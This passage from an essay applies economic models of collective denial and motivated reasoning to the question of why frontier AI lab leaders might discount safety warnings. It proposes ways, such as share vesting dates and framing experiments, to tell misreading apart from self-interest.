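Here q is the chance of good news, and θH and θL are the project's values after good and bad news. α is the share of each person's result that depends on their own effort, and the rest depends on colleagues. The right side is the loss a person suffers because colleagues continue a harmful project. Bénabou interprets the left side as the motive people would have for wishful thinking even if their colleagues' behaviour didn't affect them. If the left side is larger, the same news can't produce both states, so the group has only one stable outcome.

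For example, suppose good news has a probability of 0.8, and the project is worth 10 after good news and −5 after bad. The left side is 0.2 × 15 = 3. If 80 percent of each person's result depends on colleagues, the right side is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the condition holds. If only 40 percent does, the right side is 2 and the condition fails. When the condition holds, two groups with the same log and the same average temperament could reach opposite conclusions, provided they value hope enough to make denial tempting but not so much that they always deny bad news.

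The risk of collective denial is greatest among people who are tied to the project and can't easily leave. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held an average of 58 percent of their pension portfolios in its stock. They could have moved the money at almost any point, but most never did. The model also predicts more collective denial in ventures with complex new technology that usually pays well and occasionally ends in disaster, a description that reasonably fits frontier labs.

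Denial tends to spread from managers to their staff, because staff can lose their jobs through a manager's mistakes, while a deluded employee does the manager little harm. To an outsider, this would look like successful sensegiving or systemic power, but the staff are responding to their dependence on the manager's decisions, and the manager may have said very little.

Bénabou also describes a "curse of Cassandra", in which members of a group that depends heavily on hope refuse to listen to bad news when it arrives because hearing it makes them all feel worse. Yet if asked beforehand, the same people would choose to protect dissenters. This is a good reason to write rules for whistleblowers before a crisis, when nobody yet knows whose project they will threaten.

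The model fits frontier labs imperfectly. Their leaders often talk about catastrophe, and Hubinger was able to publish his estimate of the risk of extinction and keep his job at Anthropic. If there is denial at these companies, it probably concerns narrower matters, such as whether a particular log shows a serious problem or whether one's own lab will be more careful than the others. Anthropic's listing should weaken denial about the company's prospects, because employees who are free to sell their shares can avoid losses if it does badly. Selling shares would not protect them from a global catastrophe, so the listing gives no similar reason to expect less denial about that risk.

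### Beliefs that follow interests

Psychologists call the tendency to reach the conclusions one would like to be true "motivated reasoning". The evidence for it is decent, and Bénabou collects much of it. In two experiments, people learned how they ranked on an intelligence test and adjusted their opinion of themselves less after bad news than after good. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned the ranks at random, so that the ranks had nothing to do with the people who got them. In another experiment, people were assigned to be buyers or sellers and paid to forecast a price accurately. Their forecasts still differed depending on whether they would profit from a high price or a low one.

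Mortgage specialists did something similar with their own homes. Cheng and colleagues (2012) found that mid-level managers who worked on packaging mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. They were also slower to sell when prices fell. People who privately expected a crash are unlikely to have bought. Some of the managers may have gone into mortgages because they were already optimistic about housing, but that can't explain the experiment with buyers and sellers, because people didn't choose their side in it.

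The banks' analysts are an even closer parallel to a lab's executives. Foote and colleagues found that the analysts understood fairly well how mortgage securities would perform if house prices fell, but thought such a fall very unlikely. An executive could likewise understand every step of a safety report's reasoning and still consider its conclusion too unlikely to justify delaying a launch.

The misreading and incentive explanations therefore overlap. The head of research may sincerely believe that the 12 runs are a known issue, but believe it because the launch is nine days away. Her stake in the launch could affect how much proof she asks for. She might accept the bug theory after an afternoon's check but demand three weeks of evidence for anything worse. The safety researcher may do the reverse, and neither would feel dishonest.

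### Telling the explanations apart

We can't usually see a motive, but the explanations predict different behaviour.

| What to look at | Leaders misread the warning | Leaders understand it and put their interests first | Interests shape what leaders believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages about the warning | As reassuring as their public words | More worried than their public words | As reassuring as their public words |
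| Similar warnings after the stakes change | Same response | Different response, same private opinion | Different response and different private opinion |
| A clearer report with the same stakes | More action | Little change | More action if the stakes are low |
| A cheap chance to learn more | They take it | They see no need, or avoid creating a record | They put it off |

Some private records from labs are already public. The trial over Musk's lawsuit produced messages and testimony about the 2023 board crisis, but these mostly concern Altman's honesty and the company's survival, so they reveal little about how anyone interpreted a technical warning. Coxon's statement that executives express more fear in private than to the press fits the third column of the table, though it is one former employee's account. California's case against OpenAI could produce better evidence if the court sees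 staff messages about the 27 June alert.

Anthropic's listing on 19 November changed the stakes for thousands of people, and eleven days later the company announced its delay. Someone who suspects self-interest will say that Anthropic waited until it had the investors' money. But alarm about the Hugging Face attack had also been building for months, and one decision isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. This is evidence of how Anthropic looks to its former allies, but it doesn't explain why its leaders decide as they do.

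The dates when managers' shares vest would make a much better test. A company sets these dates years ahead, so they are unrelated to a model's recent behavior. If managers were slower to act on warnings in the month before a large block of their shares vested, different frames couldn't explain the delay. A lab would need to compare hundreds of warnings to find such an effect, but it already has the dates and probably most of the messages.

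The closest evidence on the effect of framing comes from Mayer and colleagues, who found that moral language helped employees win support for social issues. But the managers they studied weren't being asked to delay a product worth billions. A lab could give comparable managers the same report under different titles, some when a launch is close and others when it is months away. If the title mattered only when the launch was far off, the managers' interests would be limiting the effect of good framing.

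Anthropic's safety policy is among the best public evidence that cost affects a lab's response to doubt. The company applied stricter safeguards in doubtful cases when the cost was reasonable, but dropped its promise to pause, a much more expensive step. This pattern fits leaders who protect the business, but it also fits leaders with no shares, who would also ask for stronger evidence before taking a more expensive step.

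A disinterested leader and a self-interested one would differ in whose costs they count. In the made-up example, the disinterested leader would accept the $300 million delay because it prevents $400 million of damage on average, no matter who would have paid for that damage. The self-interested leader would refuse if the company had to pay for only a quarter of the damage, but agree if a new law made it pay for all of it. So if labs began to delay releases soon after such a law passed, with no new evidence about their models, we would have good reason to think their leaders had understood the earlier warnings.
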